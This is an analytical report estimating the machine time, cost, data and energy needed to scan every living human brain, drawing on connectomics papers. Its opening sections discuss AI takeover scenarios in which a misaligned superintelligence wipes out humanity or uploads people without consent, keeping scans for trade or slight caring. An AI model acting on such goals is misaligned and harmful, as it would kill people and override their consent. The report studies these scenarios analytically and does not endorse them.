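# How Long It Would Take to Scan Every Living Human Brain

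## What scanning everyone would mean and why it comes up

For people who hope to copy minds, scanning a brain means recording its physical structure in enough detail to work out later how it functioned. A hospital MRI scan is far too coarse, since each point in the image averages over tens of thousands of nerve cells. Neuroscientists get the necessary detail in small animals by cutting a preserved brain into extremely thin slices and photographing them with electron microscopes, but nobody has done this for a whole human brain.

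The idea of scanning everyone comes from a different literature, on AI takeover. Writers there ask what would happen to people if a *superintelligence*, a still hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, took control of the world with goals its makers never intended. Some of these writers suppose that it would record people's brains, whether or not it kept the people alive, and in one ending of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, machines do so. They tend to mention this in passing, without asking how long it would take. The time matters to the argument because the usual case for expecting scans is that they would use almost none of the AI's resources.

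### What the recording would contain

A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections between them, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. A neuron gathers signals from other neurons and passes a result down a long branching fibre, the axon, to the next ones, which it meets at contact points called synapses. Many neurons have thousands of partners, often in distant parts of the brain (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). Jain and Lichtman regard the complete map of these connections, the *connectome*, as the foundation for understanding how a brain works. Losing a single slice during scanning interrupts fibres whose two ends may lie centimetres apart, so it can affect the map far from the missing slice.

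Whether a connectome would be enough to recover a person is an open question. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, also lists as open questions how much data a good model needs, at what quality, and which structures are essential. The report argues that researchers must settle this before they scale up to mammals. An AI with billions of brains to record would face the same problem. It could wait until it knew what to record, or it could record much more than it needed and spend extra machine time. The connectome is the minimum target here. Recording molecular detail at every synapse would multiply the work by an unknown factor.

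A microscope produces pictures, the *raw data*, from which software and people trace the neurons and synapses. The resulting connectome, the *extracted data*, is far smaller. Tracing has been slow so far. The McGovern Institute reports that the map of a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took six years and the labour of hundreds of scientists, with help from AI tools and a worldwide community of proofreaders. A superintelligence would presumably trace much faster, and it could also keep the pictures and trace them later.

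A scan alone does not produce a running mind. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on whether copied brains could make the arrival of advanced AI safer, splits whole brain emulation (running a brain as a computer program) into two largely independent problems, scanning and "functionalization", which means building a model of how neurons behave so that a static map can run. Without that model, even a perfect scan is useless to anyone who wants an emulation. An AI that only wanted to have the recording could leave the model for later, or for whoever eventually took over the recording, so only the scanning problem determines how long the project would take.

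### Why an AI might want the scans

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought up trade as a motive while arguing against the hope that a misaligned AI would leave humanity a share of the universe. Some people expect it to do so because sound decision theory favours cooperation, or because the AI might suspect that it lives in a simulation whose owners reward kindness. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which disagrees with Soares, traces these ideas to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and presents Soares's essay as a reply to them. Soares argues that a bargain gives the AI a reason to keep its side only if humans could have told, before releasing it, whether it would, and he thinks they could not have.

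Soares then allows a partial exception. An AI that had wiped out humanity might still keep scans of human brains to trade with any aliens it later met. The AI in his example wants only paperclips, so it would keep the scans without any affection for people. Friendly aliens might buy the scans and give the people in them a small place to live. Soares finds little comfort in this, since humanity would have lost its own future and would depend on the decency of strangers.

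The motive is weak because it needs aliens within reach who care about a species they have never met and who own something the AI wants. It also does not obviously require scanning *everyone*. A buyer who wished to restore humanity might be content with ten million people, while a buyer who cared about each person would pay for each one, and Soares does not say which he has in mind. The same essay also mentions brain scans as evidence. An AI that wondered whether its makers had really been able to judge its intentions could look for the answer in their brains, which would take only a handful of scans.

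Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gives a reason to scan everyone. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, supposes that a misaligned AI might care about people very slightly, either from its own leftover preferences or because some other party compensates it for keeping them. Sparing the Earth's environment from the AI's industrial growth would take the most resources, though probably less than a billionth of what the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people physically alive, perhaps in shelters, would take less. Keeping them only as *uploads*, minds that run on computers from scans, might take about a trillionth. An AI that wanted slightly to preserve people, but wanted other things much more, might therefore choose to scan them.

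Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he doesn't derive the trillionth, which is an order-of-magnitude guess. He also thinks keeping people alive would burden the AI mainly by delaying its expansion, so for scanning to be less of a burden, it must not cause a longer delay.

A commenter on the notes objected that an AI that cares slightly about people would not necessarily give up a little for them. Suppose that preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion. A galaxy holds a hundred billion stars, and an AI that slightly preferred people to nothing could still prefer the galaxy to people. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents does not spend one per cent of their budget on apples. By the same arithmetic, even a trillionth of the total would be a hundred million stars. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring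 he means a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions the AI actually faces, and that humans show this kind of caring all the time. Even fairly utilitarian people, he argued, would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The two disagree about whether an AI's wants would resemble human wants in that respect, and neither has evidence from a superintelligence.

Even if Greenblatt is right, the scan-everyone outcome requires an AI that would give up a trillionth of its resources for people's survival but not a billionth. Such an AI is possible, but that range is narrow. Most people would also much rather stay alive in their bodies, and an AI that cared about them at all might take that into account. The range would be wider for an impatient AI. If it were racing rivals or badly wanted to start building at once, it might find storing people's brains easier than working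 around living people.

Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection, even if the copy runs perfectly well. Whether scanning counts as survival does not affect how long it would take.

### Capture, read-out and the ways of scanning

*Destructive scanning* means reading a brain by taking the tissue apart, such as by slicing and imaging it. *In-place scanning* means reading a brain inside a living person. Today's connectomes all come from destructive scanning.

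Scanning a brain involves two events that can happen years apart. *Capture* is the moment after which a person's brain structure can no longer be lost, because someone has preserved the brain or read it. *Read-out* is turning a living or preserved brain into stored data. In destructive scanning, capture comes first, because technicians have to fix the tissue chemically before they can slice it, and a fixed or frozen brain can then be stored until it is read. An AI short of microscopes could capture everyone in one campaign and read out their brains over the following decades. With in-place scanning, capture and read-out happen together, so a person's brain structure can still be lost until their read-out is finished.

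So "how long would it take to scan everyone?" has at least two answers, one for capture and one for read-out. An AI that wanted to lose as few people as possible would need to capture brains quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 60 million a year, so it would lose roughly 0.7 per cent of the people now alive for each year before capture (arithmetic). Its progress would be measured by *coverage*, the share of living people whose brains it has captured. Read-out has no such deadline. An AI that kept brains for trade might never do it, leaving the buyer to read the preserved tissue.

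### The size of the job

Population is the most certain input. The United Nations' 2024 projections put it at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026), up from the UN's figure of nearly 8.2 billion for mid-2024 (Foxen, *Growing or shrinking?*, 2024). The U.S. Census Bureau's separate projection for July 2026 is 8.2 billion (*World Population Day*, 2026). This one per cent difference is negligible in estimates that can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

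An adult human brain fills about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Adults vary and small children have smaller brains, so this is a round number for everyone. The *State of Brain Emulation* summary gives a rough check, since it puts a human brain at 30 million times the size of a fruit fly's. The fly's brain would then be 0.04 cubic millimetres, a cube about a third of a millimetre on each side, which is about right for something the size of a poppy seed.

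The world's 8.3 billion people have about 1.2 million cubic millimetres of brain each, which makes roughly 10^16 cubic millimetres in total. That is ten million cubic metres, about four times the volume of the Great Pyramid. The tissue would hold around 10^24 connections. According to the same summary, a human brain has 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so all living human brains together have the volume of about 25 trillion mouse brains.

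There seems to be no published estimate of how long scanning a whole population would take, so the whole-population totals in this report are its own calculations from published inputs. The nearest published estimate is of how many minds the world's computers could run. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* divided the computing power of all the world's hardware, between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, by estimates of what one brain needs, which range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. The highest hardware figure and the lowest brain estimate gave under a hundred million extra minds, about one per cent of humanity, while the median brain estimate gave a hundred to a thousand. The hardware figures are old and the world has far more computing power now, but the bigger problem is that the brain estimates span eleven powers of ten. Most of that uncertainty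 doesn't affect scanning, because storing a scan takes no computing power.

### The basic formula

The time for any version of the job comes from one formula:

total time = serial time + (people × work per brain) ÷ (machines × rate per machine)

*Serial time* is time that extra machines cannot shorten, because one step must wait for another. For example, chemicals need time to soak through tissue, and a brain has to reach a machine before the machine can start on it. The rest of the work can be divided among the machines. A convenient unit for it is the *microscope-year*, the amount of work one microscope does in a year.

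A mouse makes a small example. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a plan to image a mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes over about five years, which comes to 100 microscope-years. Suppose that preparing the tissue takes two months, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the microscopes share the work perfectly. Then (arithmetic):

| Microscopes | Imaging time | With two months' preparation |
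|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 years | 5 years 2 months |
| 100 | 1 year | 1 year 2 months |
| 1,000 | 37 days | a little over 3 months |
| 10,000 | 4 days | a little over 2 months |

Going from 20 microscopes to 1,000 saves almost five years. Adding another 9,000 saves about a month more, and the total can't fall below two months because preparation alone takes that long. Imaging ten mice with the original 20 microscopes would take 50 years, but if the laboratory prepared them side by side, preparation would still take only two months.

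The formula treats the number of machines as fixed, and an AI with factories would not leave it fixed. If machines help to build more machines, the useful quantity is the *doubling time*, the time in which such a stock doubles. Starting from M machines with a doubling time d, a job of Q machine-years takes

time = d × log₂(1 + 0.69 × Q ÷ (M × d))

on top of the serial time. For the ten mice, 20 microscopes that double in number every year would finish the 1,000 microscope-years in a little over five years instead of 50. The logarithm makes the answer forgiving about the work per brain, which is the input most open to doubt. Once the job is much larger than the starting stock could manage in one doubling time, making it a thousand times bigger adds only about ten more doublings.

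Errors in the doubling time matter more. The starting stock of machines is far too small for the job, so a doubling time twice as long nearly doubles the time needed to scan everyone. *Molecular nanotechnology* refers to proposed machines of molecular size that would build or inspect things atom by atom. Scientists dispute whether such machines are possible. If they are, they could both raise the rate per machine and shorten the doubling time, so estimates that assume them can differ enormously from estimates based on the electron microscope.

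## How long it takes to scan one human brain destructively

Scanning one human brain would take about a million microscope-years with the microscopes neuroscientists have used for connectomes so far. The most favourable published projection is about 11,000 microscope-years, but it assumes two techniques that nobody has tried together. With enough microscopes sharing the work, the scan would take weeks or months in either case. More microscopes couldn't shorten it further, because the chemistry and tissue handling take a minimum amount of time.

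### Fixing, cutting, imaging and tracing

Every destructive method starts by fixing the brain with chemicals such as formaldehyde, which bind its proteins into a mesh so the tissue stops decaying and keeps its shape. Technicians then cut the brain into blocks, because a whole human brain doesn't fit in any high-resolution microscope, and stain each block to make the membranes around the cells stand out. For an electron microscope, a diamond knife shaves the block into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. For a light microscope, they instead soak the block in a gel that swells and enlarges it. The microscope records the tissue as *voxels*, small boxes that each get one brightness value. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from image to image.

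Imaging takes most of the machine time because a brain contains so many voxels. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) calculated how long each leading method would need to image a mouse brain and a human brain. They assumed that software can trace neurons if the voxels are cubes of at most 18 nanometres a side, or boxes of at most 13 by 13 by 46 nanometres. Larger voxels blur the thinnest fibres into their neighbours.

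A human brain contains about 2 × 10^20 voxels measuring 18 nanometres on each side. A microscope that continuously recorded 100 million voxels a second would take about 65,000 years to scan them all. Halving the voxel's side to 9 nanometres would multiply the number of voxels by eight, and the same microscope would need over half a million years. Each smaller voxel may also need as long an exposure as a larger one, because the microscope has to collect enough electrons or light from it to distinguish the signal from noise.

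### Electron microscopy

Ordinary light microscopes blur together objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, and many axons are thinner than that. Electrons have a much shorter wavelength than visible light, so electron microscopes can resolve far smaller details, which is why nearly all existing connectomes come from them. Before imaging, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, which collect in the membranes and make them look dark.

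Collins and colleagues base their estimates on three instruments. In 2020 a team led by Yin imaged one cubic millimetre of brain in six months with six automated transmission electron microscopes, which pass the beam through each slice. At that rate, a human brain would take 3.6 million microscope-years, or three per cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe's team imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 326 days with a single scanning microscope that swept 61 beams over the tissue at once, which scales up to 1.05 million microscope-years for a whole brain. A 91-beam version is already on sale and would cut this to about 700,000 if speed rose in proportion to the number of beams (arithmetic).

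The third instrument saves time by moving the slice less often. A transmission microscope normally photographs one small tile of a slice, shifts the slice, and photographs the next. Zheng's team steers the beam so that the microscope covers nine tiles between shifts. Collins and colleagues project that this design would need 333,333 microscope-years. Zheng's team expected four such microscopes, running 65 per cent of the time, to need 37 days per cubic millimetre, which works out at about 490,000 microscope-years for a whole brain (arithmetic). The lower figure therefore assumes nearly non-stop running.

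Cutting adds little machine time. According to Collins and colleagues, 200 automatic slicers with wide blades could section a human brain in 11.4 years. That is about 2,300 slicer-years, less than one per cent of the machine time in even the fastest electron-microscope estimate. Damage is the harder problem, because slices can warp, fold or tear. A human brain would yield more than three billion slices, each 3 by 3 millimetres and 40 nanometres thick. Even if the slicers spoiled only one in a million, the scan would have over 3,000 gaps, each of which could break many fibres. One proposed remedy is to cut much thicker sections, which are easier to handle, and then alternate between imaging the surface and milling it away with an ion beam.

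### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve the details. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells when they add water, which pulls the anchored molecules apart roughly evenly. Expanding the tissue 4.5-fold in every direction multiplies its volume by 91, so a human brain would fill about 110 litres. Expanding it 24-fold multiplies its volume by 13,824, so the brain would fill nearly 17 cubic metres and be more than 3.5 metres long.

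Tavakoli and colleagues showed that the resulting images are good enough to trace. Their method, LICONN, expanded a piece of mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged it with a confocal microscope, which builds an image from scanned points of light. Imaging the piece, which measured 0.00095 cubic millimetres before expansion, took 6.5 hours. At that speed, a human brain works out to about 940,000 microscope-years, no faster than with the multibeam electron microscope.

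The large projected gains come from replacing the confocal microscope with a light-sheet microscope, which lights up a thin plane of tissue and photographs it all at once. Wang's team imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, expanded twofold, in ten days. To image the thick sample without slicing it, the team photographed the top layer of gel, dissolved that layer with ultraviolet light and repeated the process on the next. The voxels were fine enough to follow axons but too coarse for some dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals) and synapses. Collins and colleagues suppose that expanding the tissue 4.5-fold would fix this. The sample would then be about 11 times larger in volume and take 114 days to image, and a human brain would take 11,363 microscope-years.

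Nobody had tried this combination at the time of the estimate, which also assumes that the tissue expands without much distortion and that the dyes mark every membrane. Laboratories lack a proven way to cut a brain into blocks for expansion without losing fibres at the cuts. Swollen gel is hard to slice cleanly, and the usual embedding materials for holding tissue firm during cutting could stop it from expanding afterwards. Collins and colleagues suggest cutting expanded tissue with a laser, because its fibres are larger and a cut of a given width would destroy fewer of them.

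### Microscope-years for one human brain

The table lists the estimates from slowest to fastest. Figures not marked "arithmetic" come from Collins and colleagues. Every estimate is extrapolated from a much smaller sample or from a plan.

| Method | Microscope-years per human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscope, 2020 | 3.6 million | Achieved on 1 cubic millimetre |
| Multibeam electron microscope, 61 beams | 1.05 million | Achieved on 1 cubic millimetre |
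| LICONN (16-fold expansion, confocal microscope) | about 940,000 (arithmetic) | Achieved on 0.00095 cubic millimetres |
| Two light-sheet designs with 24-fold expansion | 373,000 and 545,000 | Projected, combination untested |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope | 333,333, or about 490,000 at 65 per cent running time (arithmetic) | Microscopes built, speed projected |
| 20-microscope mouse plan, scaled up | 240,000 (arithmetic) | Planned |
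| Fast, coarse light-sheet microscope, if it kept its speed at fine resolution | 21,000 to 28,000 (arithmetic) | Hypothetical |
| Light-sheet microscope with 4.5-fold expansion | 11,363 | Projected, combination untested |

The mouse scan reported by Asimov Press is only a plan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the full report behind the summary cited earlier, gives one cubic millimetre of visual cortex as the largest piece of mouse brain yet densely reconstructed. Projects then under way aimed for ten cubic millimetres, two or three per cent of the brain. Some microscopes have imaged entire mouse brains, but too coarsely to map the synapses.

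The coarse light-sheet microscope in the table is the Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM, which covers 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day. Its voxels are too large for connectomes even after 24-fold expansion. The estimate assumes that a microscope could match ExA-SPIM's rate of 230 million voxels a second with voxels at the size limits that Collins and colleagues accept. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but the result is within a factor of three of the fastest projection.

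Most of expansion microscopy's speed advantage comes from coarser voxels. The untested light-sheet combination would be 29 times faster than the beam-deflection electron microscope. It would record about 700 million voxels a second, 3.6 times the electron microscope's 200 million. The remaining factor of about eight (29 ÷ 3.6) comes from each light-sheet voxel covering more tissue. If those voxels proved too coarse for tracing through a whole brain and had to be halved in every direction, the light-sheet figure would rise from 11,363 to about 91,000. Collins and colleagues call their numbers best cases because voxel size overstates the true resolution of many instruments.

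If the microscopes run 65 per cent of the time, the estimate rises from 11,363 to about 17,500 microscope-years. Imaging proteins as well as membranes can require several rounds of staining, each followed by another pass through the microscope. Collins and colleagues note that the time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so four rounds would take about 70,000 microscope-years.

A reasonable range is therefore 10,000 to one million microscope-years per brain. The upper figure is close to what laboratories have achieved, and the lower figure requires every untested step to work. A superintelligence would probably end up nearer the lower figure, since it could optimise the dyes, gels and optics far more thoroughly than a small field of researchers. Going well below 10,000 would take more beams or cameras per microscope, which adds hardware much as building more microscopes does.

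Some newer approaches could change the figures, though none has a whole-brain speed record yet. Zanichelli and colleagues call for "intelligent imaging strategies". One such strategy is to scan quickly, then rescan slowly only where the tracing software gives uncertain results. This would suit electron microscopes, which currently take finer pixels than most of the tissue seems to need. X-ray microscopes can image much thicker pieces of tissue, so they need far fewer cuts. They have reached resolutions below 40 nanometres, enough to make out individual synapses, but only in specialised laboratory conditions. Zanichelli and colleagues say X-ray imaging at synaptic resolution is still too slow for whole brains, but Collins and colleagues recommend exploring X-rays before anyone spends heavily on a human connectome.

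### What the microscopes would cost

Collins and colleagues estimate that one microscope costs about $300,000 for the light-sheet design with 4.5-fold expansion, $500,000 for the beam-deflection design and $4 million for the multibeam instrument. With $100 million of equipment, scanning one human brain would take 34 years with light-sheet microscopes and 1,667 years with beam-deflection microscopes. By simple arithmetic, scanning one brain in a single year would require $3.4 billion of light-sheet microscopes, $167 billion of beam-deflection microscopes or more than $4 trillion of multibeam instruments.

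The microscopes could be reused, so if they lasted five years, the equipment cost per brain would fall to a fifth of those sums, or about $700 million for the light-sheet method. These figures are for small numbers of specialised instruments, many built or modified by hand. Mass production would lower the prices, and for an AI with its own factories, the materials and machine time needed to build each microscope would matter more than its price.

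### Tracing the neurons

Turning the images into a connectome has been a worse bottleneck for human researchers than taking them. Automatic tracing splits single neurons into pieces and merges separate neurons into one, and people have to find and correct both kinds of mistake. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contains about 16,000 identified cells, Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 neurons that people have fully checked.

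Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 a neuron, a human brain would cost trillions of dollars (arithmetic), and human neurons are larger and have more complex branches than those of a fish larva. The report's chapter on mice cites a 2023 estimate that checking accounts for over 95 per cent of a project's cost, but its overview says that newer AI methods have brought checking down to about the cost of imaging. Collins and colleagues describe one system, RoboEM, that corrects errors at a four-hundredth of the cost of equally accurate human work.

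A superintelligence would presumably find tracing the easiest part to speed up, because it is a software problem and different computers can work on different regions at once. How much computing it would take is unknown, and Collins and colleagues decline to estimate it because no fully automatic tracing software exists yet to measure. An AI could put off most of the tracing, but it should trace its early scans promptly, because a scanner that is slightly out of focus or loses slices produces images that look fine until someone tries to follow a neuron through them.

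### How much data one brain produces

Published estimates of the raw data for one human brain differ by about a factor of ten. Collins and colleagues estimate 205.7 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes.

Most of the gap comes from voxel size. Collins and colleagues use 18-nanometre cubes and Zanichelli and colleagues use 10-nanometre cubes, so Zanichelli and colleagues need 5.8 times as many. Collins and colleagues also allow one byte per voxel. At 10 nanometres a human brain has 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, which would take up 1.2 zettabytes at one byte each, but the larger published figure fits about two bytes per voxel. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for a mouse brain, one exabyte, also fits two bytes. The two bytes are inferred from these numbers, but together with voxel size they account for the whole difference.

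At the 2023 price of about $11 per terabyte of hard disk, storing 206 exabytes would cost $2.3 billion, and 2.8 zettabytes would cost about $31 billion (arithmetic). Both works cite an AI method that compresses electron-microscope images by up to 128 times, apparently without much harm to the tracing. At that ratio, the two data sets would shrink to 1.6 and 22 exabytes, and the disks would cost about $18 million and $240 million (arithmetic). The software can compress the images as they come off the microscope, so nobody would need to store the full uncompressed set.

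The extracted data would take up far less space than the raw data. Each synapse record would identify the two neurons it joins, which takes 37 bits per neuron because there are 86 billion of them. Another 26 bits for the synapse's strength, type and position would bring the record to 100 bits. At 170 trillion synapses, towards the upper end of current estimates, the list would take about 2 petabytes, or 2,000 terabytes (arithmetic). That is about a hundred-thousandth of the smaller raw data set and a millionth of the larger one. Storing the full shape of every branch would take more space.

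Discarding the images saves almost all of the storage, but it makes every tracing mistake permanent and loses every detail the extraction left out. The scan destroys the tissue, so it can't be imaged again. An AI unsure of what mattered in a brain would have a good reason to keep at least the compressed images.

### The time that extra microscopes cannot save

Each brain has to go through the steps in order, however many microscopes are available. Estimates of the chemistry run from days to weeks, and much of that spread depends on the size of the pieces. The time a chemical takes to soak through tissue grows with the square of the thickness. For illustration, if a reagent needed four hours to soak through a one-millimetre block, it would need about 17 days for a one-centimetre block. Collins and colleagues say that expansion protocols often take less than a week, which is the better figure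 for an AI that could cut a brain into millimetre blocks and process them all at once. That figure doesn't include fixing the whole brain, which has to happen before the cutting.

Imaging also takes a minimum time per block. At the projected speed, a light-sheet microscope would take about three and a half days to image one cubic millimetre of original tissue, so the scan would take that long even with a microscope for each of the brain's 1.2 million blocks. With 100,000 microscopes the imaging would take about six weeks, and with 11,363 it would take a year (arithmetic). Electron microscopy is easier to divide up, because many microscopes can image slices from the same block at once. A beam-deflection microscope would image a slice one millimetre square in only six or seven minutes. But electron microscopy needs so much more microscope time in total that it would be faster only with an enormous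 number of machines.

Based on the figures above, the first complete scan of a brain would take roughly two or three weeks with an established method and plenty of microscopes. That includes the chemistry, the imaging and some allowance for fixing, handling and checks. Each later brain would add little to the total time, because a new one can start every day while earlier ones are still soaking.

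### The time to develop the method

Researchers would first have to make the method work. Collins and colleagues think that mapping a human connectome by expansion microscopy might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, assuming further advances in both expansion and light-sheet microscopy, though they call this highly uncertain. They think that mapping one by electron microscopy is unlikely for a very long time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A superintelligence could put far more effort into improving the microscopy, but it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

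By the estimates above, preparing a test block, imaging it, tracing it and checking the map would take two to three weeks, because a block of one cubic millimetre must go through the same chemistry as a whole brain. The total time depends on how many of these experiments must be done one after another. An AI could try a thousand gels and dyes in the same fortnight, but it couldn't use the results before they came in. Three rounds in a row would take about two months, and eight would take four to six months (arithmetic). A sensible AI would then scan a whole mouse brain to find the problems that appear only at the joins between blocks. With 500 microscopes, that would take hardly longer than one block.

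This suggests two to six months for developing the scanning method, if the microscopes are available when each round needs them. The number of rounds is a guess. It would be lower if a superintelligence could work out the right protocol from existing data, and higher if protocols failed for unexpected reasons, as they often do in biology. Building the microscopes also takes time, and this work could overlap with the experiments only if the microscopes' design were settled early.

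Running an emulation would take longer than scanning, because it also needs a model of how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with enough detail to see individual signals. They consider this out of reach for a mouse with any foreseeable technology. They propose learning in small animals how structure determines function, then applying this to larger brains for which only the structure is available. That work requires living tissue. Making neurons glow when they fire requires an added gene, which takes days to weeks to become active when a virus delivers it, and months to years when researchers breed animals that carry it. Studying how synapses change with learning also means waiting while the animal learns.

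A superintelligence might replace some of these experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse, but it would still need living tissue to check the simulations. So the first working emulation could easily come many months, and possibly more than a year, after the scanning method was ready.

Only an emulation can fully show whether a scan recorded enough. A map with every synapse in place might still lack a receptor protein that the model needs to behave correctly. Because scanning destroys the tissue, anything missed by scanning a person too early could not be recovered. Extra rounds of staining for many proteins would reduce this risk somewhat, but would take several times as much machine time. Keeping most of the brains in storage until a few test emulations worked would reduce it further, and the only drawback would be the delay.

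## Machines, energy and data for eight billion scans

Scanning every living person's brain within a few years would take trillions of microscopes, even with the fastest design proposed so far. Factories that build more factories could make that many in a few decades at the growth rates analysts have estimated for fully automated industry, and sooner if industry could double every month. Energy is the harder limit, because scanning with anything like today's microscopes would take more power than the Earth could supply, however quickly an AI built them.

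### How many microscopes

The fastest projected microscope would take between 11,363 and about 17,500 years to scan one brain, depending on how much of the time it runs, so 16,000 is a reasonable working figure. Multiplying by 8.3 billion people gives 133 trillion microscope-years. To finish in one year, an AI would need 133 trillion microscopes, almost one for every square metre of dry land.

Collins and colleagues put the price of a light-sheet microscope at $104,000 to $300,000. At $200,000 each, the fleet would cost about $2.7 × 10^19, which is about 225,000 times the roughly $120 trillion of goods and services the world produces in a year. Electron microscopes would cost far more.

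| Method | Microscope-years for everyone | Cost of a fleet that finishes in one year | Years of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet with 4.5-fold expansion, never stopping, $300,000 each | 9.4 × 10^13 | $2.8 × 10^19 | 240,000 |
| Working figure, $200,000 each | 1.3 × 10^14 | $2.7 × 10^19 | 220,000 |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope, $500,000 each | 2.8 × 10^15 | $1.4 × 10^21 | 12 million |
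| Multibeam electron microscope, $4 million each | 8.7 × 10^15 | $3.5 × 10^22 | 290 million |

Materials are a better test at this scale than today's prices, because a factory making billions of microscopes would make them far more cheaply than a laboratory does. If a microscope weighed 100 kilograms, the one-year fleet would weigh 13 trillion tonnes, equal to 7,000 years of steel production at the present rate. One kilogram of copper in each would use more than a hundred times the world's known copper reserves. Aluminium can replace copper in most motors if they are somewhat larger, but substitutes would not solve the problem of total weight.

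The other equipment would add little to the power demand. If a robot spent one hour cutting, staining and loading each cubic millimetre of tissue, scanning everyone would take about 1.1 trillion robot-years. At one kilowatt each, the robots would use less than 2 per cent as much power as the microscopes. The one-kilowatt figure comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the first post in a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

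The computers for tracing neurons would also add little. Binder's post describes an eight-chip AI server that performs about 3 × 10^16 operations a second and draws 12 kilowatts. If tracing took 1,000 operations per voxel, a one-year campaign would need about 1.8 billion of these servers. Even at 100,000 operations per voxel, the servers needed would use about 3 per cent as much power as the microscopes. The expanded gel would fill just under one cubic kilometre, most of it water. People already withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year.

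### Energy

If each microscope draws 500 watts for its laser, camera, motors and control computer, scanning one brain would take eight megawatts for a year, or 70 million kilowatt-hours. This estimate is proportional to the assumed wattage. The world generates about 3,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person per year. To scan everyone with one year of present world electricity, an AI would have to cut the energy per brain nearly 20,000-fold.

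The one-year fleet would draw 6.6 × 10^16 watts, about 40 per cent of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels could not supply this even if they covered the entire surface of the planet, oceans included. They would convert only about a tenth of the incoming sunlight into electricity, because clouds and air block part of the light and ordinary panels convert only about a fifth of the rest. Nuclear reactors could in principle supply more, but the heat would stay on the Earth. The scans would release about 2 × 10^24 joules in total, enough to warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by about 14 °C.

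Spreading the work over more years lowers the power needed but not the total energy. A century-long campaign would still need about 180 times the world's present electricity supply throughout. To reduce the total, an AI would have to use less energy per voxel or record fewer voxels.

At 500 watts, a microscope would use about a millionth of a joule on each voxel, and hardly any of that is physically necessary. A photon of visible light carries about 4 × 10^-19 joules, so collecting even a thousand of them per voxel would take less than a billionth of the energy the microscope uses. Most of the energy goes into electronics and into producing light that never reaches the camera. A phone's image sensor uses very roughly a billionth of a joule per pixel. A microscope that efficient throughout would cut the energy for the whole job by a factor of a thousand, to about 18 years of present world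 electricity. Cutting it much further would also require improving on good image sensors.

An AI could record fewer voxels by making each one larger. Collins and colleagues describe one way to keep neurons traceable in the resulting blurry images, by giving each neuron its own mixture of coloured labels so that software can tell neighbouring fibres apart. Simulations suggest this could work, but nobody has measured how much larger the voxels could be. Living neurons also have to make many of these labels from added genes, so the method would not suit a brain that nobody had prepared beforehand.

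### Letting the fleet grow

No AI would begin with trillions of microscopes. It would start with a small stock and the factories to enlarge it. A fleet of M machines that doubles every d years contains M × 2^(t/d) machines after t years. Adding up the work that it does from the start until time T gives

work = (M × d ÷ 0.69) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Setting this equal to the job, Q machine-years, and solving for T gives the growth formula introduced earlier:

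T = d × log₂(1 + 0.69 × Q ÷ (M × d))

The table applies it to Q = 1.3 × 10^14 microscope-years, starting from 10,000 microscopes. The last two columns show the results if the fleet must stop growing when its power use reaches 10 per cent or 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and then finishes the job at that size. Generating even 1 per cent would take solar panels on about a third of the world's land.

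| Doubling time | Time by the formula | Fleet's power at the end, compared with sunlight | Time with a 10 per cent limit | Time with a 1 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33 years | a quarter | 34 years | 65 years |
| 1 month | 3 years | 3 times | 6 years | 40 years |
| 1 day | 6 weeks | nearly 100 times | 4 years | 38 years |

Faster doubling makes the energy problem worse, because a fleet that grows faster has less time to work, so it must be larger when it finishes. Its final size is about 0.69 × Q ÷ d. Shortening the doubling time from one year to one day would raise the final fleet from 92 trillion microscopes to 34,000 trillion, more than 200 for every square metre of land. Under the 1 per cent limit, going from monthly to daily doubling saves only two years out of forty.

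The formula also leaves out other limits on daily doubling. Half the microscopes would be less than a day old when scanning ended, but a light-sheet microscope takes several days to image a cubic millimetre of tissue, so the newest ones could never finish a block. If manufacturing used 100 megajoules per kilogram, making a 100-kilogram microscope would take as much energy as running it for nearly eight months. A fleet that doubled daily would then use about 160 times as much energy for making microscopes as for running them.

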